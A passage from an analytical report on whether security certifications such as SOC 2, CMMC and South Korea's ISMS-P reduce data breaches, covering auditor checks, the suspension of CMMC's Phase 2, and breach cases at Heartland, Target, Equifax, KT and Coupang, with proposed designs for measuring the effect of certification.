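Liu (2023) found that the probability of a breach was 0.8 percentage points lower in firm-years with no reported weakness, after adjusting for size, industry, year and other factors. About 69 percent of firm-years had no reported weakness, and the average breach rate was 1.2 percent. These figures imply breach rates of roughly 0.95 percent without a reported weakness and 1.75 percent with one, a relative risk of 0.54.

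This is a plain association, unlike Liu's two main tests, so selection may explain part of it. A breach can also lead a company to report a weakness it would otherwise have missed, which would make clean reports look more informative than they are. Liu found that companies reported more weaknesses after their auditor had learned from a breach at another client, so the number of reported weaknesses also depends on how hard the auditor looks. A clean control report from a careless auditor is weaker evidence than the average relative risk suggests, and the same is probably true of a SOC 2 report without exceptions.

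### Checking a SOC 2 auditor

A customer can assess the accounting firm before reading its report. Journal of Accountancy recommends asking about the firm's size, capacity, qualifications and peer review results. The most useful questions may be how many SOC 2 reports the firm signed last year and how many people did the testing, because the answers indicate how much time each client got. If the firm also audits listed companies, its PCAOB inspection reports are public. They don't cover SOC 2 work, but criticism of how the firm tests computer controls would be relevant.

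The customer should also ask how the provider found its auditor. A referral from the company that sold the compliance software does not disqualify the auditor, but the customer should find out whether that company promised a result or a date and whether it drafted any part of the auditor's report.

In the report itself, the descriptions of the tests matter most. "Inquired of management" means that the auditor asked the provider and accepted the answer. That may be enough to establish who approves a policy, but to check whether former employees can still log in, the auditor should have compared a list of departures with the list of active accounts. The controls should also fit the business. For instance, a payroll company's report should cover changes to employees' bank details. A report that could describe any software company probably came from a template, and a customer with several suppliers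 that use the same auditor can check for this by comparing their reports.

A SOC 2 report with no exceptions deserves a closer look. If a provider has 92 controls and each has a 3 percent chance of failing a proper test, the chance that none fails is 0.97^92, or about 6 percent. For a small provider with 30 controls, the chance is 40 percent, so one clean report is weak evidence of lax testing. But if every report an auditor has issued is clean, the auditor probably isn't testing very hard, and customers can reasonably ask what share of its reports contained exceptions last year.

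Liu's second test suggests also asking the auditor whether any client has had a breach after a clean report, and what the firm changed in its testing as a result. An audit firm that has signed hundreds of reports and never heard of a breach at a client has either been very lucky or has not followed what happens to its clients afterward.

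## CMMC: checking what defense contractors claim

The US defense department created CMMC because it had reason to doubt its suppliers' claims about their security. Since 2016 it has required contractors to apply 110 security requirements, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Contractors agreed to this when they signed their contracts, and the department mostly relied on their word that they complied. According to GAO, the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently. Congress then ordered the department to develop a common security framework for the industry.

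For most contractors, CMMC therefore adds a check on compliance with existing rules rather than new rules. Its effect on breaches depends on how far contractors had fallen short of those rules and how much of the shortfall the check removes.

### Self-assessed scores and verified ones

As a first step, the Department of Defense's interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), required contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and enter the result in a government database, starting November 30, 2020. Contractors start at 110 and subtract one, three or five points for each requirement they have not met, so a score can fall far below zero. The rule set no minimum score (JD Supra, 2020), but contractors had to give a date by which they expected to reach 110.

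Synack's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reports that government assessors examined 220 contractors over three years, until about 2022, and found that three quarters had not implemented baseline controls. Those contractors had to sign agreements to fix the weaknesses. John Ellis, who led the Pentagon's assessment center, complained that firms took far too long to make the fixes, according to Inside Cybersecurity.

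The share among all contractors may have been even higher, because Inside Cybersecurity describes the early assessments as voluntary, and firms with poor security rarely volunteer. But a firm can fail without being badly protected. As with PCI DSS, a firm missing one requirement counts the same in the pass rate as a firm missing fifty.

Nobody seems to have published a more useful figure, the average difference between a firm's own score and the one a government assessor gave it. The department has the data, because a contract clause requires it to post scores from government assessments to the database that holds the self-assessed ones (Department of Defense, 2022). The main difficulty would be that firms may correct their own scores after a government visit, so the comparison should use each firm's last self-assessed score before the visit.

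Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that submitted a positive score although an evaluation had scored it at minus 142. The case ended in a settlement, so it is probably much worse than average.

Honest self-assessments can also be too generous. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the mock and government assessments that followed. It says that IT staff who report a gap to company leaders may seem to be reporting their own failings. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessments for its existence, but this admission is unflattering enough to be credible.

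Two surveys by companies that sell to defense contractors found that contractors' confidence was rising faster than their ability to prove compliance (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). In another survey, which MeriTalk describes, only 63 percent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment passed at the first attempt, even though nearly all of them had paid for help to prepare.

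The pass rate was 63 percent, compared with 25 percent in the earlier government checks. But the later firms chose to be assessed and hired the assessor, so the difference doesn't show how much contractors improved.

### Requirements and costs

CMMC's three levels differ in how many requirements they have and who checks them. A delivery schedule might count as ordinary contract information (Level 1), while a technical drawing of a missile part would count as sensitive defense-related information (Level 2, with an outside assessor).

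| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | Sensitive, not defense-related | 110 | The firm, every three years | In force |
| 2, certified | Sensitive and defense-related | 110 | Outside assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | Critical | The same 110 plus 24 more | Outside assessor, then the department, every three years | Suspended |

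Level 2 is stricter than ISO 27001 because a firm can't drop a requirement by writing a justification. In an outside assessment, at least three certified assessors check 320 objectives. But the firm can still limit how much of its business they examine. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same standard, built a separate cloud environment for sensitive information. That is sensible security, but the certificate then covers only that environment.

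The department estimates that an assessment costs up to $117,768, while the federal Small Business Administration estimates that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure probably includes the cost of meeting the requirements, which the Cyber AB says is by far the larger expense. Its own costs included specialized cloud licenses, an outside security provider and extensive documentation. It found that a second login factor, limits on access, logging and prompt patching reduced its risk most, and that much of the paperwork did little to reduce it.

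If the $593,800 is mostly the price of security measures, it is weak evidence for scrapping the certificate, because the department has required contractors to have those measures for years. A firm that already had them in place would pay only for the assessment and upkeep.

If certification halved a breach rate of 2 percent a year, the department would get one fewer breached firm a year for every 100 it certifies. At $117,768 per firm every three years, each avoided breach would cost about $3.9 million. At $593,800 per firm, it would cost about $19.8 million. That could be a low price for protecting the design of a fighter jet but a very high one for protecting drawings of a bracket.

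### The rollout and its suspension

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over 36 months, starting on November 10, 2025. In Phase 1, contracts mainly require self-assessments. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessments for defense-related sensitive information.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. The department, which now calls itself the War Department, gave two main reasons: the requirements were driving small firms away from defense work, and there were too few assessors to examine everyone by November (War Department, 2026). Until the department reinstates the requirement or writes a new one, contractors need neither the outside assessment at Level 2 nor the government one at Level 3, according to Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026).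 Program managers may still require self-assessments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026).

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Firms that would have paid for the assessments had a financial reason to support it. The department said it would rely on self-assessments and government-led checks in the meantime. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of early December 2026, the department does not seem to have reinstated outside assessments, so most contractors are again assessing their own compliance.

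The Cyber AB objects that self-assessment has already failed, and the government checks of 220 contractors support it on that point. It also says that third-party certification works, citing about 2,000 contractors certified at Level 2 since early 2025. That number shows that some firms can pass, but it isn't evidence that they have fewer breaches. The Cyber AB also argues that small firms can afford to comply because about 80 percent of the assessor organizations are themselves small businesses and have met the same standard. But complying is much easier for a cybersecurity consultancy than for a machine shop.

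Both sides agree that an assessment every three years is a poor way to track security. The rules can also discourage improvements. According to the Cyber AB, a certified firm that makes a significant change to its network must pay for another full assessment, so a manager may put off replacing an old system with a safer one. The Cyber AB proposes assessing only what has changed and reducing the burden on firms that monitor their controls continuously.

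### Who checks the assessors

CMMC's rules require more vetting of outside assessors than the other schemes' rules do. An assessor organization must meet 12 requirements, and government assessors examine the organization's own security. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed how 11 organizations were authorized. All 11 had met ten of the requirements. But the Cyber AB had authorized two without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct, and four without verifying that the person in charge of quality control was certified. It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on staff or under contract.

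These are gaps in verification, and the assessors may have been competent. The audit came before the first Level 2 certificates, so it found no bad assessments. But the department had built CMMC because it could not rely on contractors' claims, and it then had no process for confirming that the Cyber AB authorized only qualified assessors. The inspector general made ten recommendations. When the audit came out in January 2025, one was closed, four were agreed but unfinished, and five were unresolved.

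GAO reviewed the program's planning in March 2026 and found that the department had addressed six of the seven elements of a comprehensive strategy. The seventh, planning for outside factors that could derail the program, was weak. GAO warned that there might be too few private assessors and that small firms might leave because of the cost. Officials replied that they had not assessed these factors because the department could not control them, and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. Four months later the department cited the same two problems as its reasons for suspending Phase 2.

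The number of authorized assessor organizations grew from 92 in December 2025 to more than 110 by August 2026, but experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands. An assessor with a waiting list has less reason to please any one client, but a shortage also raises prices and tempts assessors to hurry.

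GAO is concerned that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of verifying compliance. They could also distort the figures. If the department waives the requirement for firms that are struggling to pass, the remaining firms will have a better pass rate and probably fewer breaches, even though no firm has become safer.

GAO also pointed out that Level 2 is based on the second revision of the NIST standard, from 2020, which NIST replaced with a third in May 2024. Updating assessors' training and exams could take up to a year after the department changes its rules. The outdated requirements probably matter less than whether firms meet them at all, since most of the firms in the early government checks did not.

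### What the department measures

GAO recommended in 2021 that the department develop outcome-oriented performance measures for CMMC. These would track what the program is meant to prevent, such as thefts of defense information, as well as the number of certificates issued. GAO now counts the recommendation as implemented, but its 2026 report does not list the measures, and the department does not seem to have published any results.

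There also seem to be no published breach figures by certification status, and no announced plan to produce them. As a result, one side of the debate over the suspension cited costs and the other cited the number of certificates. The department justified its decision with evidence on costs and had no public estimate of the number of breaches that outside assessments would prevent.

The department could probably compare breach rates for certified and uncertified contractors using its own records. Contractors must report cyber incidents, and still had to after the suspension. Assessment results are in government systems, and entries in the score database carry codes that identify the contractor, which an analyst could match against the incident reports. The 2,000 certified contractors provide about 2,000 firm-years of data annually, close to the 2,300 needed to detect a fall in the breach rate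 from 2 to 1 percent.

### Using the rollout as a test

A simple comparison of these firms would suffer from selection bias. Contractors that certified before they had to may be unusually careful, which would mean fewer breaches, or may hold information that attracts foreign intelligence services, which would mean more. The original rollout offered a way around this problem, because a contractor would have needed the certificate when a contract that required it came up. Two similar firms might have certified a year apart only because one had a contract up for award in 2026 and the other in 2027.

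The researcher would group firms by the date a contract first required the certificate, whether or not they got it on time, which keeps firms with waivers in the comparison. The researcher would then compare how incident rates changed in the early and late groups, as Liu did for auditors' first inspections.

Several things could still bias the result:

- Certified firms may notice and report more of their incidents, which could hide a real benefit. Incidents that the government discovers through its own intelligence work would be a better measure, because they don't depend on the firm's logs.
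- Late firms prepare in advance. If they add controls a year before their own deadline, their incident rate falls too, and the comparison understates the effect.
- Program managers may put the requirement in the most sensitive contracts first, so the early group would be bigger targets.
- Some firms will leave defense work. Suppose half of 100 firms have a breach rate of 1 percent and the other half 3 percent. If 25 of the riskier firms leave, the average falls from 2 to about 1.7 percent without any firm improving. The department would still have a safer supply chain, but the certificate would have sorted firms, not protected them.

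The suspension has removed the deadlines that this test relied on. A weaker version could compare firms that had booked assessments for the months before July 13 with firms booked for the months after, including any that canceled. At about 100 certificates a month, six months of bookings would give only about 600 firms in each group. Many firms in the second group have probably gone ahead anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to one survey were still working toward Level 2 or already had it. If 60 percent of the second group certified on schedule, the measured difference would shrink to 40 percent of the true effect, and the study would need about six times as many firms.

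The department could run a much better test if it brings outside assessments back. There will probably still be too few assessors for everyone at first, so some firms will have to wait. The department could assign deadlines by lottery among firms of similar size that handle similar information. A lottery would be fair, and the firms with early and late deadlines would differ only by chance. The department would need to decide before the lottery which incidents count, and to keep tracking firms that leave.

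## How to investigate a breach at a certified firm

Neither one breach nor hundreds at certified firms can show that a certificate is worthless without a comparison to similar uncertified firms. If 50,000 firms hold a certificate and 1 percent of them are breached each year, there will be 500 cases a year. The list of cases would look the same whether the breach rate at similar uncertified firms was 2 percent or 0.5 percent.

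Studying only breached firms can't show how often assessors miss faults. Suppose 100 firms with a serious fault apply for a certificate. Assessors find the fault at 80 of them and make them fix it, but certify the other 20 with the fault still in place. If most of the later breaches happen at those 20, an investigator who looks only at breached firms will find a missed fault in most cases, even though the assessors caught four out of five.

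A case study can show how a particular breach happened despite the certificate, which is useful because the remedy depends on the cause. If the breached system was never in scope, a wider scope might help but stricter assessors won't. Widening the scope won't help if the firm stopped patching a month after the assessor left.

### Five questions to ask

**Was the breached system in scope?** The investigator needs the certificate's scope statement, or the system description in a SOC 2 report, that applied on the day the intruder got in, since the firm may have changed it afterward. With many cases, the answers also allow a rough comparison between in-scope and out-of-scope systems at certified firms. If 70% of breaches start outside the scope, that favors the certificate only if less than 70% of the firms' exposure lies outside it.

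Whether a control lapsed after the assessment depends on when the fault began. If the assessor visited in March and the firm failed to install a patch released in June, the failure counts as a lapse.

**Did the assessor miss a failure?** If the fault was already there in March, the assessor overlooked it, drew a sample that didn't include it, or knew of it and left it open as a minor failing. Only the audit report or the assessor's working papers can show which of these happened, and they rarely become public without a court order. Because a fault is easier to spot after a breach, the investigator should also ask whether an ordinary assessor would have found it.

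**Did the attack fall outside the standard?** A firm can meet every relevant requirement and still lose data, for instance through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Such a breach shows a limit of the standard rather than a mistake by the assessor.

**Did the breach come through a supplier?** An intruder may use a supplier's login or steal data that the supplier holds. In either case, the investigator has to find out whether the assessor examined the connection to the supplier.

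The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. Intruders usually need several things to go wrong, and a breach attributed to a single cause often turns out to have three.

### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for merchants, announced in January 2009 that intruders had been recording card data on its network. Prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies. According to a federal court's summary in a shareholder lawsuit, the attack began on December 26, 2007, when hackers sent database commands through a payroll application. Heartland kept them from taking payroll data but missed the malicious software they left behind, which later spread to the payment system.

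An assessor found Heartland compliant with PCI DSS in April 2008, about four months after intruders entered its corporate network. By the company's account, they reached the payment system in May. The faulty code was years old by then, and according to a 2010 discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, neither yearly audits nor Heartland's own monitoring had caught it.

The fault came before the assessment, which rules out a later lapse. The assessor was not necessarily careless, though, because PCI DSS lets a firm leave systems out of the assessment if it isolates them from card data, and a payroll application is an obvious candidate. If the assessor accepted that separation without testing it, that was a serious mistake, because the intruders crossed it within weeks. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors after the breach. This fits the card industry's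 claim that no compliant firm is breached, but it doesn't show what the assessor could have seen in April.

Target, the American retailer, said it had passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Two months later, intruders put software on its tills that copied about 40 million card numbers, and they took contact details of up to 70 million customers. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported in 2014 that the intruders apparently got in with a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. They then moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the systems that held customer data, and the staff inferred that Target had not isolated those systems properly. Target's security software raised alarms, but the company does not seem to have acted on them in time.

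The usual description of this as a supplier breach explains only how the intruders got into the network. A contractor's login should not give access to the tills. The weak isolation probably existed at the September assessment, since few retailers rebuild their networks just before Christmas, so the assessor may have missed it. Staff ignored the alarms after the assessment. No assessor could have foreseen that, but one could have asked to see how staff had handled earlier alarms.

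### Equifax and PowerSchool

Critics of ISO 27001 often mention Equifax, the American credit bureau that lost data on about 148 million people in 2017. The press reported that year that a unit of the accounting firm EY had certified Equifax to the standard. The certificate's scope does not seem to be public, and without it the case can't be used as evidence for or against ISO 27001.

The intruders entered Equifax through a web portal where consumers disputed entries in their credit files. According to a 2018 report by staff of the House oversight committee, the makers of a software component in the portal disclosed a serious flaw on March 7, 2017. Equifax told its staff to patch it within 48 hours, but nobody patched the portal. The intruders got in on May 13 and stayed for 76 days. A device meant to inspect the portal's traffic had been unable to do so for 19 months because an encryption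 credential had expired.

If the portal was in scope, Equifax had two different kinds of failure. The missing patch was a lapse, since no assessor could have found it before March 2017. The blind device is harder to excuse, because at least one yearly surveillance audit should have taken place during those 19 months, and the assessor either missed the problem or never looked at the device. If the portal was out of scope, the criticism for both failures should go to whoever drew the scope so narrowly, not to the assessor.

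This difficulty is worse for SOC 2 because the reports are not public. PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores school records, advertised SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to its customer support portal and copied records from schools' databases. A Massachusetts student pleaded guilty in 2025, and prosecutors said the stolen data concerned more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

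Press reports said that the login needed no second factor. An auditor could easily have tested for that, but only if the system description included the support portal. Outsiders can't check whether it did, but a school that received the report can look for the portal in the description and then read how the auditor tested remote access. If the portal is missing, the report covered the software the schools bought but not the tool that could reach all of their data.

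### South Korea's 27 breached firms out of 263

South Korea is the best place to study breaches at certified firms because it has a national certificate and government investigators publish their findings. The Korean scheme, ISMS-P, has been in force since November 2018 and combines an older security certificate, ISMS, with one for personal data, according to *ISMS-P* by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and accredited bodies carry out the ISMS audits, and that a certificate lasts three years with a review each year. Large online services and major internet providers must hold ISMS, while ISMS-P has so far been voluntary.

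In December 2025, after a run of large breaches, PIPC and KISA figures showed that 27 of 263 certified companies had experienced breaches. That is about 10 percent, but it is not a yearly breach rate. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that the figures led to criticism of the scheme as a formality.

The published figure of 27 breaches has no time period attached, so the annual breach rate depends on the period assumed. If the 263 companies had held certificates for an average of three years, they would have 789 firm-years between them, and 27 breached firms would mean a rate of about 3.4 percent a year. The rate would be about 1.5 percent if all the companies had been certified since the scheme began, and 10 percent if all 27 breaches happened in 2025. Some of the breaches may have happened before the firm was certified, since the published figure doesn't exclude this.

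The count also includes each breached firm once, regardless of how many breaches it had or how large they were. Coupang, an online retailer, had four leaks after it was certified. A firm that emailed a spreadsheet to the wrong customer may be counted the same way, because the count covers breaches "of varying scale".

The 263 is also uncertain. Asia Business Daily calls it a cumulative total, but also reports 278 certifications in 2023, 230 in 2024 and 248 in 2025, which add up to far more than 263. The yearly numbers may include renewals, and 263 may be the number of firms with a valid certificate in late 2025. If so, firms that had a breach and then left the scheme are missing from both numbers.

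Even a correct yearly rate would need a comparison group. Firms that hold ISMS but not ISMS-P would be a sensible one, since many are also large online services. Comparing them with ISMS-P holders would show what the personal data part of the certificate adds, but not what certification as a whole does.

The government could do this study with records it already has. KISA knows when each certificate began, and companies must report breaches to PIPC. If certified firms have a breach rate of 3.4 percent a year and comparison firms have twice that, the study needs about 650 firm-years in each group, or 263 firms followed for two and a half years.

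### The 75 percent figure

A second figure has circulated alongside the 27 firms. In October 2025 a member of parliament publicized science ministry data showing, according to the article, that "the rate of security breaches at ISMS-certified companies exceeded 75%" in the first half of the year. This is very unlikely to mean that three quarters of certified firms suffered a breach, because the figure for ISMS-P firms is about 10 percent, although ISMS covers a different and larger group.

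The 75 percent figure in Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* is almost certainly growth in the number of breaches compared with the year before, because the headline lists breaches as "up 50%" at private companies and "up 75%" at ISMS firms. The article gives no counts, so the 75 percent rise could be from 4 to 7 or from 400 to 700.

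Breach growth of 75 percent at certified firms and 50 percent at others is weak evidence about whether certified firms are safer. If the number of firms in each group stayed the same, the relative risk rose by a factor of 1.75 / 1.5, or about 1.17. A relative risk of 0.5 would have become 0.58, so certified firms would still have had a much lower breach rate. If the ratio of certified firms to other firms also rose by a factor of 1.17, the relative risk did not change.

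Half-year growth figures are also unstable. The full-year total of reported incidents rose 26 percent, from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도 도입 로드맵* (2026), a paper from South Korea's national AI strategy committee. The two sets of figures may not count the same things, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on six months of data.

The lawmaker blamed the previous government's simplified version of ISMS, which reduced on-site inspections. The change may have done harm, but the sixteenfold rise in damage at ISMS firms between two governments, the article's most dramatic figure, happened before the simplification. To test the claim, the ministry would have to compare firms that went through the simplified assessment with firms just too large to qualify for it.

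### SK Telecom and KT: the network outside the certificate

SK Telecom, a mobile carrier, lost data on about 23.2 million users in April 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*, the intruders first put malicious software on the company's servers in August 2021 and eventually took the data from the home subscriber server, the database a mobile network uses to recognize its customers' phones. The stolen records included the secret keys stored on SIM cards.

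SK Telecom held an ISMS-P certificate throughout the public debate about the breach, but the certificate covered customer services such as T World (accounts) and T Membership (loyalty), not the telephone network, which includes the subscriber server. Anyone who took the certificate to mean that SK Telecom protected its customers' data was relying on an assessment that did not cover the most sensitive part of that data.

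A wider scope might well have helped. The company stored the authentication keys in plain text and neglected security updates, according to MLex (2025), and assessors routinely look for both faults. But the company also missed its own chance to catch the intruders when it noticed unauthorized access to the subscriber server in February 2022 and didn't check for malicious software, Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* reports. Major internet providers have to hold the older ISMS certificate, so an assessor may have examined the network under that scheme. If so, the breach is partly a case of assessors missing a fault, and the usual description of it as a scope problem understates their responsibility.

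PIPC ordered SK Telecom to get ISMS-P certification for the affected network. This was a reasonable way to close the gap, but it applied to one carrier, and the next case involved a different one.

KT, a rival carrier, discovered in September 2025 that criminals were charging mobile payments to its customers. They had copied login credentials from lost femtocells (small base stations that KT installs in homes and shops with poor reception) into their own equipment. Customers' phones connected to that equipment, and the criminals intercepted the codes that confirm payments. PIPC (2026) found that they had access to KT's internal network for almost eleven months. The breach exposed data on 16,647 subscribers, 368 of whom lost a total of about 240 million won (roughly $180,000).

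KT had made this easy by keeping its femtocell credentials valid for ten years and accepting connections from other carriers' networks and from abroad. Like SK Telecom's, its ISMS-P certificate covered some IT services but not the telephone network, and PIPC recommended that KT extend it. The same gap at two carriers suggests that the scheme's rules on scope were at fault, as well as the two firms.

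The investigation of KT also found a breach that nobody can classify. Intruders got in through a website for roaming and rental services and infected 38 servers on KT's IT network with malware. These servers might have been inside the certificate's scope. KT found out in March 2024 and did not report it. In 2025 it deleted logs from ten servers while officials were checking whether it had the same infection as SK Telecom, and PIPC could not establish what the intruders did. Cases like this are missing from any table of causes, and they are probably not a random sample, because a firm with an embarrassing failure has more reason to destroy the evidence.

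### Coupang: a breach inside the certificate

Coupang's case is the most damaging to the scheme because its certificate covered its whole service. The company first obtained the certificate in March 2021 and renewed it in March 2024. In November 2025 it reported a leak of customer data that investigators traced to a former employee.

The thief was a developer who had worked on Coupang's login system. When a customer logs in, the system issues an electronic pass signed with a secret key, and other parts of the service accept the pass as proof of identity. According to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records*, the developer took a signing key before leaving and later used it to forge passes for other people's accounts. Coupang's gateway did not check whether a pass had been properly issued. After some trial runs, the thief collected data automatically using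 2,313 internet addresses. The stolen information included names, phone numbers and delivery addresses.

In February 2026 a joint team of officials and outside experts put the Coupang leak at 33.67 million records. In June PIPC put it at about 37.5 million people. According to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*, the joint team counted how often the thief opened the page where members edit their details, whereas PIPC counted about 33.2 million members and at least 4.3 million other people whose details appeared in members' delivery addresses.

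The developer left in December 2024, and Coupang did not replace the key. The renewal audit had taken place nine months earlier, so it could not have found this lapse. But the yearly review should have fallen around March 2025, three months after the developer left. An assessor who asked what had happened to the keys that a few recent leavers could access might have found the lapse, if this developer had been in the sample.

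Other faults were probably older. The joint team examined Coupang against the ISMS-P standard and found that it had not separated software development from live operations, and that developers had access to the live key system. PIPC found that staff could view signing keys in plain text even when their work did not require it. Arrangements like these usually date back years, and the thief knew of weaknesses in the key system while still working there. Nobody has published when the faults began, so it isn't certain that they existed at the renewal in March 2024. Most likely, assessors missed a basic fault and a lapse then turned it into a breach.

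The joint team had the benefit of hindsight, but that matters less here than in the PCI DSS cases. The faults it named were the ones the thief had used, not an overdue scan found by searching hundreds of requirements. The team also found that a current Coupang developer had a signing key stored on a laptop, against company rules. The Korea Times (2026) reports that a science ministry official called the breach a clear management failure and "not a sophisticated attack".

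Some of the evidence in the Coupang case is missing because the company deleted five months of web access logs by hand and left an automatic deletion system running, even though PIPC had ordered it to preserve its records (박, 2026, *개보위, 쿠팡 사태 '총제적 관리 실패' 결론…근거는*, ZDNet Korea). The same article reports that about 2.5 million of the leaked records should already have been deleted, because Coupang's own rules required it to delete them after customers closed their accounts.

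Coupang disputes parts of the joint team's account and stresses that the former employee did not reach payment data, passwords or government identity documents. That limits the harm to customers but is irrelevant to whether the certified controls worked.

### Revoking certificates

Until Coupang, no company had come close to losing its ISMS-P certificate. Korean law allows revocation on four grounds: obtaining the certificate by fraud, refusing or obstructing the follow-up reviews, no longer meeting the standard, and seriously violating data protection law. The law requires revocation only for fraud, and it was unclear what counted as a serious violation.

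On December 29, 2025, the government clarified that a certified company will in principle lose its certificate if its violation harms more than 10 million people, if it breaks the law repeatedly, or if it acts intentionally or with gross negligence and the social impact is large. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches* also reports that yearly reviews will concentrate on internet-facing systems, access rights and patching. A company legally required to be certified has a year before it must reapply, and it won't be fined for lacking a certificate during that time.

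The threshold of 10 million people is easy to apply, but it depends more on a company's size than on its conduct. A company with 5 million customers could lose every record it holds without reaching the threshold, and would then lose its certificate only under the vaguer tests. The grace year gives a company time to fix its systems, but it also takes a firm with proven problems out of the yearly reviews.

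Revocation has been slow. In February 2026 the government said that it would normally ask for improvements first, then issue an order, and begin revocation only if the company still did not comply. PIPC fined Coupang 624.7 billion won in June, including 423.6 billion for the failures behind the leak. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) reports that a Seoul court ruled against Coupang in November in its challenge to that part of the fine. 박 (2026), in *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문*, reports that KISA then notified the company of a hearing on December 9, 2026 about its certificate. A certification committee will decide afterward whether to revoke it. PIPC has left the committee to decide whether the December 2025 rules apply to a breach that came before them.

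The certificate Coupang renewed in March 2024 expires in March 2027. A customer who looked it up at any time in the year after the leak would have found it valid, and revoking it now would shorten it by about three months. Revocation would still stop Coupang from advertising the certificate or using it to ask for lower fines, but a scheme that takes a year to react gives buyers little warning.

Researchers will have to keep Coupang in the certified group for 2025 whatever the committee decides, because leaving it out would make certified firms look safer than they were.

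### The reform of April 2026

On April 10, 2026, the science ministry and PIPC announced an overhaul of ISMS and ISMS-P. Most of the changes address causes that the breaches had exposed. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* summarizes the main points.

The scope will gradually expand to all equipment connected with the certified service, and it must include important systems that are reachable from outside. The networks of SK Telecom and KT would have been hard to leave out under such a rule. Assessors will spend longer on site, ask for live demonstrations and run more penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Dedicated teams will look for vulnerabilities at the most important firms. Regular checks will continue between assessments, and a company that does not fix a serious defect in time will lose its certificate. Three tiers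 (enhanced, standard and simplified) will replace the single standard, with telecom operators in the enhanced tier.

ISMS-P will also become compulsory for mobile carriers, operators of major public systems, identity verification agencies and companies that handle large amounts of personal data. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, expects the stricter follow-up rules to apply from the second half of 2026 and the rest in 2027.

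A preliminary check of a few essentials will come before the main audit. Shin & Kim lists the authority of the security and privacy chiefs, an inventory of data systems and internet-facing systems, passwords and encryption, and patching. The encryption check might have caught SK Telecom's plain-text keys. Coupang's main weaknesses were that developers had access to live keys and that one key remained valid after its owner left the company. Neither is obviously on the list, so finding them would still depend on the main audit.

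Under the reform, a survey after each assessment will rate the body that carried it out, and the results will affect how many assessments it gets the following year. This could backfire if the assessed companies fill in the survey, because an assessor who finds a lot of faults may get less work. It would be better to rate assessors by how often KISA finds serious faults they missed when it rechecks a sample of firms.

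Parliament also passed an amendment to the Network Act on March 12, 2026. It strengthens ISMS certification for operators whose breaches could seriously endanger lives or property, according to Shin & Kim's *개정 정보통신망법 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026). The amendment also requires the science minister to rate the security of certain large online companies and publish the results. Published ratings would let researchers check whether firms with poor scores go on to have more breaches, which they can't do with certificates that show only pass or fail.

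The details of the compulsory scheme are still in dispute. In July 2026 BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the government not to count data that a company processes for its clients when deciding whether the company must be certified. Cloud providers would benefit, since they hold a lot of data for others. The exemption would be risky if it covered suppliers that hold data for many certified firms.

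Compulsory certification will make Korea's breach figures harder to interpret, because careless companies will join the certified group. But the thresholds for revenue and data volume allow a good test, because companies just above a threshold should be much like those just below it, except that they must certify. If PIPC counts breaches in both groups for several years before and after 2027, the comparison could give the first good estimate of how a national security certificate affects breach risk.

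### Cases by cause

None of these breaches clearly fell outside what the standards require. That fits the view that firms mostly lose data through failures of basic controls, but official reports are likely to exaggerate this pattern because regulators investigate to find broken rules. A breach at a firm that had met every requirement would give them little to punish and might never lead to a long report. The cases are also famous, so the number in each category is not an estimate of how common that cause is.

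| Firm and certificate | Breached system in scope? | Most likely main cause | Other failures | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, PCI DSS | Payment system yes; payroll application unknown | Assessor missed an old fault | Firm did not find the intruders' software | Whether the assessor tested the separation of the two networks |
| Target, PCI DSS | Yes | Supplier's stolen login | Weak isolation of card systems; alarms ignored | Whether the assessor examined the isolation |
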